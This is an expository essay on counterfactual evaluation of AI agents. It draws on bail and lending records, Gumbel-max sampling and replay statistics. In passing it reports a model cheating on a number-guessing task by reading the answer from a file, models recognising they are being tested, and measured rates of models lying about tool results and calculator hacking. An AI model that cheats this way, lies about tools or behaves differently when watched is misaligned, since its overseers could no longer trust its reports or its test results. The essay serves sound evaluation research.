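# Checking what an AI would have done when only one branch was observed

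## The problem: only one branch is observed

Between arrest and trial, a judge in the United States can release a defendant without conditions, release them under supervision, set money bail, or detain them in jail (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). The law presumes the defendant innocent, so the judge should detain only people at high risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and has to guess who they are. The court eventually finds out whether the guess was right if the defendant is released, but nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come back to court.

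Court records can make this gap hard to see. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) uses 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from January 2016 to June 2020. Only 0.01% of defendants denied bail failed to appear, typically because of an escape or a death. The rest appeared because they were in jail, but taken at face value, the records make them look like the most reliable defendants in the state.

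The same kind of gap can arise with an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools. Suppose an agent asks to run a command that rewrites a database, and a human reviewer blocks it. The command might have deleted a year of orders, or it might have harmlessly reformatted a column. Because it never ran, there is no result to inspect. Two options, allowing and blocking, are enough to show the problem, but reviewers can have more, as judges do. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of tool-using agents on long tasks, has nine, including allowing an action, narrowing its scope, requiring approval for it and blocking it.

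The branches of a decision point are the courses events could take from it, and only one of them happens. A claim about a branch that did not happen is counterfactual. Examples are "The agent would have deleted the data if nobody had stopped it" and "The model would have answered the same without the hint." Either claim could be true, but it is hard to know what would count as evidence for it. Researchers on bail, lending and medicine have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with records of human decisions, so applying their methods to an AI system requires an argument that the system is similar to human decision-makers in the ways that matter.

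### Potential outcomes

Statisticians call the outcomes a case would have under each possible decision its potential outcomes. A defendant has one outcome under release and another under detention, and has both before the judge chooses. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference."

For yes-or-no decisions, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, use a short notation that fits an agent's requests as well as it fits bail. X stands for what the records contain about a case. D is the decision, with D = 1 for allowing and D = 0 for refusing. Y\* is the outcome if allowed: 1 if the bad event would follow, 0 if it would not. Every case has a Y\*, including the refused ones. The outcome that enters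 the records is Y, where

Y = D × Y\*.

| | Bail | Loan | Medical test | Agent request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | current charge, prior convictions | income, credit history | vital signs, medical history | the command, the files it touches |
| D = 1 | the judge releases the defendant | the bank grants the loan | the doctor orders the test | the reviewer allows the action |
| Y\* = 1 | after release, the defendant would miss court or face a new arrest | with the loan, the applicant would default | the test would find a heart attack | the action would cause a harmful change |

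The formula sets Y to 0 whenever D = 0, whatever the value of Y\*, so blocked requests get the same zeros as harmless ones. The zeros recorded for the court appearances of jailed defendants in Pennsylvania are of this kind. It is safer to treat Y as missing wherever D = 0.

Some papers use Y\* for something else. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the outcome decision makers care about, such as reoffending, and uses Y for a recorded proxy, such as rearrest. The gap between outcome and proxy exists for agents too, because someone has to decide what counts as harm, and it would remain even if every branch were observed.

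### Why more records of the same kind do not help

Data have selective labels when an earlier decision determines which cases have an observed outcome. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its main example and points out that the cases with observed outcomes are not a random sample of all cases.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem as a graduate student while advising a company that wanted software to help decide on very small loans. Human loan officers had made all the past decisions. Where the software would have refused a loan that an officer granted, the company could use the repayment record to check which decision was right, but where the software would have granted a loan that an officer refused, there was no repayment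 record. The company therefore couldn't check whether the software was right to approve loans its staff had refused, which was the question relevant to expanding access to credit.

A similar problem arises in hospitals. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients. Treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed recovery outcome, and for the rest the researchers rely on experts' guesses, which they admit are imperfect.

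If judges detained people at random, missing outcomes would do little damage, because released defendants would differ from detained ones only by chance and their outcomes could be used to estimate everyone's. Holland calls this the independence assumption, and randomization makes it believable. Judges do not detain people at random, however, so a model trained only on the defendants they released estimates outcomes for that group. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) stresses that this is different from estimating the outcome for a new defendant, which is what a court would need.

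If the records contained everything that influenced the judge, a researcher could compare detained and released defendants with the same X. Records are usually incomplete, and confounding occurs when an unrecorded factor affects both the decision and the outcome. For example, the reviewer of an agent's command might know that a certain folder feeds the live payment system, while the log contains only the folder's name. That fact makes the reviewer more likely to block the command and the command more likely to do harm, so allowed commands that look identical in the log are a poor guide to what the blocked one would have done. Confounding can change practical conclusions. In loan data from a large Australian bank, Rambachan and colleagues found that a standard credit score looked more accurate for higher-income applications than for lower-income ones if they ignored confounding. They then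 calculated how much confounding would make that difference vanish over all applications, so readers can judge whether that much is plausible.

Overlap is the separate requirement that every kind of case had some chance of each decision. Learning about Y\* requires only half of this: for every X, there was some chance of D = 1. Laws and policies can rule that out. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where an arrest for murder can make a defendant ineligible for release before trial. If no such defendant is released, any claim about what they would do has to be based on other kinds of defendants. Similarly, if a company tells its reviewers to block every deletion of a production database, its agent log will have no outcomes for those deletions.

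This is a problem of identification, meaning whether unlimited data of the available kind, plus stated assumptions, would determine the answer. That question comes before sample size. The 90,732 Pennsylvania cases contain no outcomes under release for detained defendants, and ten million such cases wouldn't either.

The data can't supply the missing outcomes, so Steging and Zbiegień tried five ways of handling them. The first kept the recorded labels, which assumes that every jailed defendant would have appeared. The second assumed that every one of them would have failed to appear. The third dropped the jailed defendants. The fourth also dropped them, but gave more weight to released defendants of the kinds that judges seldom release, which is sound only with overlap and without confounding. The fifth filled in each missing label from the 52 most similar defendants with a usable outcome.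 Each approach has some justification, but none can be verified from the records. The choice of approach changed the models' predictions, sometimes by more than switching to a different type of model did.

Assumptions that are too weak to determine a quantity exactly may still limit it to a range. The ends of that range are called the bounds.

### How an AI's branch goes unseen

A blocked action is the closest parallel to detention. A reviewer made a decision about a particular request, and the log contains that decision but not the outcome under the other decision. The notation applies unchanged, with D as the reviewer's choice.

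Testing leaves a different kind of gap. A developer observes a model in a sandbox, with invented users and fake accounts, but wants to make a claim about how it behaves with real ones. If D = 1 marks the observed setting, every case from actual use has D = 0. Situations were not assigned to the two settings at random, and overlap fails for any situation that arises only in actual use. The model may also recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), in which case the setting itself influences its behavior.

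Branches also go unobserved when nobody blocked anything or changed the setting. For example, a user asks a model a question with a hint in the prompt, and no one asks the same question without the hint. Every prompt has untried variants, so this gap is always present. It matters when someone makes a claim about one of those variants, such as that the hint made no difference. This is the easiest gap to close if the model is still available.

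### What a saved model changes

The same defendant cannot be observed under two different decisions, but an AI model may be different. Two cases from Holland help to explain why. In one, a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program cannot also spend that year on the standard program. In the other, a person finds out whether a switch controls a light by flicking it. The second method works only under two assumptions. These are temporal stability, which means that the response does not depend on when one tries, and causal transience, which means that the first try does not affect the next.

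A defendant meets neither condition, since a month in jail or a month free changes a person's life. A saved model comes much closer to the light switch. Loading the same weights with the same text removes any trace of the earlier run, and the response stays stable for as long as the provider serves the same model with the same settings. The response is often random, so one may have to run the model many times and count how often each response occurs.

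*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that also runs through the bail literature, that existing logs contain outcomes only for the actions taken. Courts cannot rerun a decision, but the researchers could because they worked in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tool-using agents. They saved its state at 1,036 decision points. From fresh copies of each state, they made the agent take each permitted type of action (asking the user, searching, making a reversible change, making an irreversible one) and then let it finish the task freely. This produced 3,115 outcomes, about three per decision point, where an ordinary log would have one.

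Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, did something similar with agents that search for evidence to answer questions, and ran into two difficulties. First, the saved state has to include things the agent never sees, such as a tool's internal counters and the identity of the search index, or the branches will not start from the same state. Second, replaying every decision takes too much computing. If researchers replay only some decisions and choose them by some criterion, the ones they skip are not a random sample, so limited computing recreates the selective labels problem. Meng, Sun and colleagues therefore picked decisions at random with known probabilities, then used a standard statistical correction to account for those probabilities.

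D'Amour notes that an AI system's decisions, unlike a human's, can be replayed on old cases. The most important limit of re-running is that it recovers only the decision, not what would have followed from it. A lender can run new software on last year's applications and see which of the refused ones it would have granted, but still not know who would have repaid. Similarly, a re-run can show that an agent would have sent an email to a customer, but not what the customer would have done next. Finding that out requires simulating the customer, and the result is only as good as the simulation.

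Investigators also can't restore the state at the time of the agent's request if nobody saved the code and data as they stood then. *BLINDSPOT* includes restoring an earlier state among its interventions, but only where the operation is reversible. If a company has retired the model and its weights are unavailable, an investigator can only study the log, much as a researcher can only study records of old bail decisions.

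### An invented agent log

Suppose a coding agent makes 10,000 requests to change a company's software. Human reviewers allow 8,000 of them and block 2,000. Of the 8,000 that run, 160 end in a harmful change. A manager divides 160 by 8,000 and concludes that without reviewers, 2% of the agent's requests would have been harmful.

The 2% is the correct share with Y\* = 1 among the allowed requests (D = 1). But the manager's conclusion is about all 10,000 requests, and 2,000 of those have no recorded outcome. The two shares agree only if the blocked requests would have done harm at the same 2% rate. That would be believable if reviewers blocked at random, but presumably the company asked them to block the dangerous requests. If they did this well, the blocked requests would have done harm more often than the allowed ones, and the manager's figure is too low. It could also be too high, if reviewers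 blocked clumsy commands that would have done nothing and allowed polished ones that broke things. We can use the log to put a floor and a ceiling on the true share, but we can't tell from the counts alone whether 2% is too low, too high or about right.

Asking what would have happened "without reviewers" raises a separate problem, because writing a single Y\* for each request assumes that its outcome depends only on the decision about that request. D'Amour, discussing a method that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for bail, explains that the outcome must not depend on how anyone reached the decision or on what anyone decided about other cases. That may be reasonable for defendants, but it is doubtful for a coding agent, because an allowed command changes the code that later requests act on, and a blocked one may lead the agent to try something else. Some of the 10,000 requests probably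 exist only because a reviewer blocked an earlier one. Without reviewers, the agent would have produced a different list of requests, possibly of a different length. The log is better suited to the narrower question of how many of these same 2,000 requests would have ended in a harmful change if reviewers had allowed each one as it stood.

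## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

In the narrower question about the 2,000 blocked requests, only one thing changes and each request stays the same. Most counterfactual claims about AI models are less specific. For example, before checking the claim that "the agent would have deleted the file even without that instruction," we have to decide whether it is about the agent's action or its consequences, what exactly changes, what stays fixed, and whether it is about one run or many.

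### Pinning down the claim

"Deleted the file" can mean that the model wrote a delete command or that the file was gone afterwards. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate equation for each, with its own random noise. As with the agent's email to a customer, re-running the model can check only whether it writes the command.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show how a learned model of the environment can mislead. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, then learned a model of the illness from records that left out blood glucose and diabetes. About a tenth of the patients had died even though the learned model implied that they would most likely have lived under a new treatment policy. But when the researchers ran the new policy in the simulator,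 it did worse than the old one.

The change also needs exact wording. "Without that instruction" could mean deleting the sentence, replacing it with a neutral one, or telling the agent the opposite, and each gives a different prompt. Even a small edit can change the output a lot. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, write a story about a sea captain who finds a treasure and ends up alone. They edited the opening sentence and let the model continue with the same random numbers, so any difference came from the edit. Removing the word "trusty" changed only the last few words of the story, but replacing "sea" with "blue" gave the captain a happy ending.

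The details held fixed are easier to overlook. Chatzi and colleagues also had the model invent census records, in which sex comes early and income late, with occupation and other details in between. They changed a person's sex in two ways. In the first, they kept all the other details that come before income. In the second, they let the model rewrite everything after sex. The first tests what the person would earn as a woman with the same job, and the second tests what she would earn if her job could differ too. Under both, most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, but the changes in income varied more under the second.

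One can remove the instruction and restart the agent's whole task, or remove it from the transcript as it stood just before the deletion and re-run only the last step. In the second case, the transcript may still refer to the instruction, in a remark such as "as you asked, I'm freeing up space." The essay *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* describes a similar difficulty. A journalist blurts out in court that the defendant took part in a street brawl, and the judge tells the jury to act as if the defendant hadn't. If a juror assumes there was no brawl but keeps every other fact, the juror needs another explanation for the journalist's outburst and the judge's order. The juror might infer a conspiracy to frame the defendant, but that would suggest he is innocent, which the judge didn't mean. One of the essay's remedies is to change the surrounding facts too, as little as possible,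 so that nobody ever mentioned a brawl. For the agent, that means restarting from the point where the instruction first appeared, or editing out later references to it and reporting those edits.

The last choice is whether the claim is about a rate or a particular run. A rate claim might be "If we delete this sentence from the system prompt and start the task afresh, the agent issues the delete command in 40% of runs." A single-run claim would be "In Tuesday's run, the agent would have issued the delete command even if this sentence had been missing." *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) similarly distinguishes between asking what to expect from a different policy and asking what would have happened to one individual, given what did happen. The second question needs a full causal model, including how chance affects the outcome. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation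 from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version of the distinction to language models, calling rate questions "interventional" and keeping the word "counterfactual" for questions about a particular output.

### Why one run is harder than a rate

Suppose a developer runs an agent many times from the same starting point. The agent deletes a file in 70% of runs with a certain instruction in the prompt, and in 40% of runs without it. The developer can estimate both rates more precisely by doing more runs. An investigator then picks one run in which the agent had the instruction and deleted the file, and asks whether the agent would have deleted the file in that run without the instruction.

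This run ended in a deletion, and the same chance events might have led to one in the other branch too. If they had no bearing on that branch, the answer would be 40%.

To see what the two rates allow, give each run two potential outcomes, one with the instruction and one without. Let q be the share of runs that would delete the file in both cases. The two rates then fix the rest of the table:

| | Would delete without it | Would not delete without it | Total |
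|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes with the instruction | q | 0.7 − q | 0.7 |
| Does not delete with the instruction | 0.4 − q | q − 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so q must be at most 0.4 (from the bottom-left cell, 0.4 − q) and at least 0.1 (from the cell q − 0.1). The investigator's run belongs to the 70% in the top row, so the chance that it would also have deleted the file without the instruction is q divided by 0.7. That chance is between 0.1/0.7, or 14%, and 0.4/0.7, or 57%.

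At the upper end, the instruction causes deletions in 30% of runs and never prevents one. At the lower end, it causes deletions in 60% of runs and prevents them in 30%. The lower end is possible because the same instruction can cause deletions in some runs and prevent them in others. In many runs, an instruction to clear out old files might lead the AI to delete something it would have left alone, while in others it might lead the AI to list the folder first and find that the file is still in use. The true mix could be anywhere between these extremes.

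The range matters for assigning blame. Oberst and Sontag compare such questions with medical malpractice cases, where the patient has to show that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the doctor's mistake. Here, the chance that the deletion would not have occurred but for the instruction is between 43% and 86%, so we can't determine from the two rates whether the instruction was more likely than not necessary.

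More runs would make the 70% and the 40% more precise but would not reveal q, because each run happens either with the instruction or without it. This is the same identification problem as in the bail records. Statisticians call a way of pairing up the outcomes on two branches a coupling. Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026) point out in *TACC* that infinitely many couplings fit the same two sets of probabilities, so getting a single answer requires an assumption about which coupling is right.

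### The Gumbel-max model

Researchers working on language models usually get that assumption from the Gumbel-max model. A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a separate piece of software, the sampler, picks one. Gumbel-max is one way to pick:

1. Take the logarithm of each token's probability as its score.
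2. For each token, draw a random number g from the Gumbel distribution. One can do this by drawing u evenly between 0 and 1 and computing g = −log(−log u).
3. Add each token's random number to its score and choose the token with the highest total.

Over many draws, each token wins as often as its probability says it should. To get a counterfactual, change the prompt, let the network compute the new probabilities p′, and add the *same* random numbers to the new scores:

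original token = the t with the highest log p(t) + g(t)

counterfactual token = the t with the highest log p′(t) + g(t)

To apply this to the file, we can simplify the agent's decision to one draw between two tokens, "delete" and "keep". The table shows two runs in which the agent deletes the file when the instruction is present. It lists the total for "delete" first, then the total for "keep".

| | Noise for delete, keep | Totals with the instruction | Totals without it |
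|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.64, −1.00: deletes | 0.08, −0.31: deletes |
| Run B | 0.3, 0.5 | −0.06, −0.70: deletes | −0.62, −0.01: keeps |

In run A, the noise favors deletion strongly enough that the agent would still delete the file after the change. In run B, it doesn't. The outcome depends only on the difference between the two random numbers. With the instruction, the agent deletes the file if the noise for "delete" minus the noise for "keep" exceeds log(0.3/0.7), about −0.85. Without the instruction, the difference has to exceed log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Any difference above the higher threshold is also above the lower one, so every run that would delete the file without the instruction would also delete it with the instruction. Therefore q is 0.4, and the answer is 57%, the upper end of the range.

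A different sampler gives the lower end. It draws one number u uniformly between 0 and 1. With the instruction, it deletes the file if u is at most 0.7, and without the instruction, it deletes the file if u is above 0.6. The deletion rates are still 70% and 40%, but a run would delete the file both with and without the instruction only when u is between 0.6 and 0.7, so q is 0.1 and the answer is 14%. Nobody would build a sampler like this, but no number of runs could distinguish its outputs from those of the Gumbel-max sampler.

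### The assumption behind the 57%

Oberst and Sontag brought Gumbel-max into counterfactual reasoning to rule out answers that seemed wrong to them. In their example, an action leads to one of four outcomes, and changing the action changes the probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability under the original action | Probability under the new action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
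| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Suppose outcome 2 happened. A textbook way to sample is to lay the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and pick the one where a random number lands. Reusing that number under the new action gives outcome 3 if the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, but outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. The order is arbitrary, and no data could show which one is correct. Outcome 3 is also a strange answer, because the new action made it less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 unchanged.

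Oberst and Sontag's remedy is a condition they call counterfactual stability. If outcome i happened, the other branch can have a different outcome j only if the new action multiplied j's probability by more than it multiplied i's. In the example, the new action leaves outcome 2's probability unchanged, multiplies outcome 3's by 0.83 and multiplies outcome 4's by 2.5. Stability therefore rules out a switch from 2 to 3 but allows a switch from 2 to 4. Oberst and Sontag prove that Gumbel-max always satisfies the condition.

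With only two options, stability alone determines the answer, without Gumbel noise. Removing the instruction multiplies the probability of keeping the file by 2 (from 0.3 to 0.6) and the probability of deleting it by 0.57 (from 0.7 to 0.4). By the stability rule, a run that kept the file with the instruction can't switch to deleting it. The bottom-left cell of the earlier table is therefore zero, so q must be 0.4. Oberst and Sontag prove more generally that with two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, an older assumption from epidemiology that a change pushes every case in the same direction or not at all. The 57% therefore comes from assuming that the instruction never prevents a deletion. Oberst and Sontag say that data cannot test assumptions of this kind.

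Ravfogel and colleagues defend the assumption of Gumbel noise with a result from the psychology of choice. If a chooser adds independent noise from one common distribution to each option's score and takes the highest total, then with more than two options, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. This singles out Gumbel-max among models of that form, but the form itself is still an assumption. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their choice as an appeal to precedent and accept that other mechanisms could also satisfy stability.

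Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models*, show that stability can permit counterfactuals it was apparently meant to exclude. They also object to picking one model when many satisfy stability, and propose computing the range of answers across all of them.

In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) take up the idea of a range and give a small example where the Gumbel-max result looks odd. A system could have moved to state 0, 1 or 2, and moved to state 1. They ask what would have happened from a different starting point, where the system goes to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Gumbel-max raises the probability of state 2 to 0.65. But state 2 was possible in the observed step and didn't happen, so it is hard to see why the observation should make it more likely.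 Without any assumptions, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, which is too wide a range to be useful. Lally and colleagues therefore add to stability the rule that seeing an outcome can't make it less likely on the other branch, and failing to see a possible outcome can't make it more likely there. In their example, neither state's probability may rise, so they stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

That rule also helps with the deleted file. Even without stability, it implies that a run that deleted the file is at least as likely as an average run to delete it without the instruction. This narrows the range from 14–57% to 40–57%. Someone who thinks the instruction might sometimes prevent a deletion could still accept this weaker rule and report the narrower range.

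The range should also reflect uncertainty about the rates. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the bounds to cases where the probabilities are known only approximately. If the developer knows the 70% and the 40% only to within five percentage points, the range widens from 14% to 57% to 0% to 69%. The lower bound comes from rates of 65% and 35%, and the upper bound from rates of 65% and 45%. More runs would narrow the range back to 14% to 57%, but no further.

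Sinnott and colleagues tested the effect of choosing the wrong coupling, partly on simulated systems where they could compute the true counterfactuals. The wrong coupling made counterfactual errors three to nine times larger even when the model fit the data equally well, and more data didn't fix the problem.

### What recording the random numbers settles

A claim about what would have happened is easier to check for an AI system than for a patient, because engineers wrote the system's sampler and can save the random numbers it used. Chatzi and colleagues do this by storing the state of the random number generator at every token. Reusing only the initial seed isn't enough, because if one feeds an edited beginning back to the model and restarts the generator from that seed, its first number goes to the first new token instead of the position where the sampler originally used it.

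If the noise values were saved, the claim has a yes-or-no answer for a given run. If the logged noise was 1.0 and 0.2, as in run A, that sampler would have deleted the file without the instruction too. If nobody saved the values, one can still infer which ones were possible. For each token in an existing text, Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise that would have made the sampler choose that token. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so repeated draws give a range of counterfactuals. In the file example, 57% of the draws would lead the sampler to delete the file even without the instruction. Inferring the noise this way requires assuming that the sampler used Gumbel-max, while using a saved record does not.

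Saving the random numbers does not settle whether they are the right thing to hold fixed. Chatzi and colleagues repeated their experiment with the end-to-end sampling method, where the answer depends on the order of tokens in the vocabulary. The model and its probabilities were the same, but the counterfactual texts differed from those produced with Gumbel-max and were on average further from the originals. If an agent used the end-to-end sampler, an accurate replay has to use it too. The result would be true of that software, but it is a strange basis for saying what the model was likely to do, since reordering the vocabulary could change the answer without measurably changing the model's behavior. Anyone making a single-run claim from a replay should therefore name the sampler and state that the random numbers were held fixed.

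Long outputs are harder to replay because each saved number belongs to a position in the text. If the changed run inserts one extra word, every later number applies to a different point in the sentence. When Chatzi and colleagues renamed their captain from Lyra to Maeve, the replayed story matched the original at first and then diverged. An agent may write thousands of tokens before it deletes anything, and an early difference can lead it to a different plan. The 57% applies to a single draw between two tokens. For a whole run, Gumbel-max doesn't guarantee that the instruction never prevents a deletion. The share could fall anywhere from 14% to 57%, and finding it would take many replays. Many samplers used in practice first discard unlikely tokens. These lose the stability guarantee even for a single token, although in the experiments their replays still stayed closer to the original than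 fresh samples did.

The claim doesn't need to be checkable if the aim is only to produce a similar text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays saved noise to rewrite student work so that it would earn a different score while staying close to the original. The rewrite can be useful even if it isn't what the student would have written.

### Matching tokens or matching meaning

The two token-level methods test somewhat different things. Chatzi and colleagues change the text and keep the model, while Ravfogel and colleagues mostly keep the prompt and edit the model's weights or internal activations to see what else the edit changes. In one test, they edited GPT2-XL, an older and much weaker model, to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. About 55% of the regenerated sentences placed it in Rome, and the rest still placed it in Paris. Many also changed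 in unrelated ways, which the researchers attributed to side effects of the edit or to associations the model already had.

Pona and colleagues argue that both methods hold the wrong thing fixed when the model is an agent. Suppose an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide, and we want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion. In the lion scene, option 2 is to face the animal. Because the agent chose the token "2" with the bear, a token-level method makes "2" more likely with the lion, so a cautious choice counts as evidence for a reckless one.

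The proposed alternative, abstract counterfactuals, puts each action into a category that means the same thing in both scenes, such as cautious or bold. The method first infers the noise from the category of the observed action, ignoring which token expressed it. It then uses that noise to work out the likely category in the new scene, and finally picks among the actions available there, favoring those that fit the category. In the lion example, the cautious options 1 and 3 become more likely. The method needs only samples from the model, not its internal scores, so an outside investigator could use it. But it needs many samples, and someone has to choose the categories or have another model propose them.

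To compare the methods, Pona and colleagues steered GPT2-XL toward writing biographies of women instead of men and looked at 250 biographies. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases under the token-level method and in 4% under theirs. With categories another model proposed, the figures were 38% and 12%.

These results show that the method preserves the category it was set to preserve, but not that its counterfactuals are closer to the truth, because nobody observed the true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues had treated changes of profession as an unwanted side effect of steering, and therefore as something worth finding. A method that carries the profession over from the original text would hide much of that effect. One should let the profession vary when studying what steering does to the model's output, but keep it when asking how this particular nurse's biography would read with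 a different gender.

Moving from tokens to categories doesn't make the answer testable either. Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals, averaged over the noise, reproduce the rates one would get by re-running the model. This is a sensible requirement, but many other couplings meet it. For the agent with the file, the natural categories are "deletes the file" and "doesn't". They avoid the problem of different commands that do the same thing, but the rates are still 70% and 40%. Without a further assumption, the answer for a single run could be anywhere between 14% and 57%.

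## Running the model again

The file-deletion example assumed known rates of 70% with the instruction and 40% without it. An investigator who starts from a log and one suspicious deletion has to measure these rates by putting the agent back in the same situation many times and counting how often it deletes the file. Rebuilding the situation is usually the hard part.

### The procedure

1. Restore the context: the same model version and settings, and everything the agent had received by the decision point, including instructions, messages, tool results and files.
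2. Make one change and write down its exact wording.
3. Sample many runs from the changed context, and as many from the unchanged one.
4. Have a person or another model grade the runs without knowing which context each came from.
5. Compare the two rates and report the uncertainty of the difference.

The unchanged runs are useful because the log contains only one run, and a rebuilt situation never exactly matches the original. If a missing file makes the agent more cautious, it probably does so in both sets of runs, so comparing the two sets removes at least some of the error. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) uses this design to test models that play the part of a user. It replays each recorded session both unchanged, as a control, and with one deliberate change, such as a different user profile. Each replay starts from the same files and opening message, with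 a fresh copy of the agent in its own workspace.

Investigators should choose the alternative action before looking at what the agent did. Meng and colleagues drew their alternatives using only what came before the decision, because an alternative picked to suit the original action can make a bad decision look good. They also reused random draws across the two branches where they could. This makes the difference between the branches less noisy without changing the rate in either one.

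The measured rate also depends on the restart point. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking a number-guessing task that it could cheat on by reading the answer from a file. They then restarted it after each of two different opening paragraphs of reasoning. It cheated in 96 of 147 runs after one (65%) and in 63 of 167 after the other (38%). Re-running only the last step keeps the influence of the earlier reasoning, so anyone reporting a rate should state where the runs began.

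For the uncertainty, let p₁ and p₂ be the two observed rates and n the number of runs in each set. The standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

With deletion rates of 70% and 40% and 100 runs in each set, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that on either side of the 30-point difference, so the instruction raises the deletion rate by somewhere between 17 and 43 points. With 1,000 runs in each set, the interval is 26 to 34 points.

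### When nothing happens in 300 runs

If the agent doesn't delete the file in any of 300 re-runs, its true deletion rate could still be about 1%. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no deletions in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 runs, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 1% is roughly the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level. When no deletions occur, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

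At a 1% rate, an agent that meets this situation 10,000 times a day would delete about 100 files a day. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. These limits hold only if the grader catches every deletion. If it misses half of them, the limit after 300 clean runs is 2%.

A count of zero is harder to interpret when the event has already happened once. Suppose the agent deleted the file on Tuesday, but 300 re-runs of Tuesday's unchanged context produce no deletions. Tuesday's run may have been a rare one, or the restored context may lack something that prompted the deletion. The investigator can't tell which from the count, so they have to search the log for missing material.

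### Simulating a release before it happens

OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by re-running old conversations with only the model changed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers take conversations that people had with an older model and cut each one after a randomly chosen user message. The candidate for release then writes the next reply to the remaining text, called the prefix. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and a grading model with fixed instructions counts the familiar kinds. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that contain it.

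After the release, the developer runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model. The developer therefore soon sees something very close to the unobserved branch, which is rare for a counterfactual claim.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They left out enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, from harassment and sexual content to lying about what a tool returned. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team revised its forecasts after the release but finalized them before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

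One test was whether the forecasts got the direction of change right. The baseline was Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that OpenAI had collected because earlier models handled them badly. It covers only disallowed content. Among the comparable categories whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the baseline's six misses were on extremism, where none of the models had given an unsafe reply to its prompts, so it predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the scores were closer, with simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

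OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be predicted as about 15 or 7. The categories range from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, so much of the correlation comes from some kinds of misbehavior being common and others rare, which the previous model's rates already show.

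A tougher baseline is therefore to assume that nothing changes from the last model. Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that simulation would beat this for GPT-5.4, and it didn't. It scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score depends on how improbable each forecast made the observed count, so large misses on common misbehavior weigh heavily. Three categories mattered most:

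| Rate per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual (the "no change" forecast) | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation detected a threefold rise in lying about tools, which a developer would badly want to know about before a release. But its misses on the other two categories outweigh that success.

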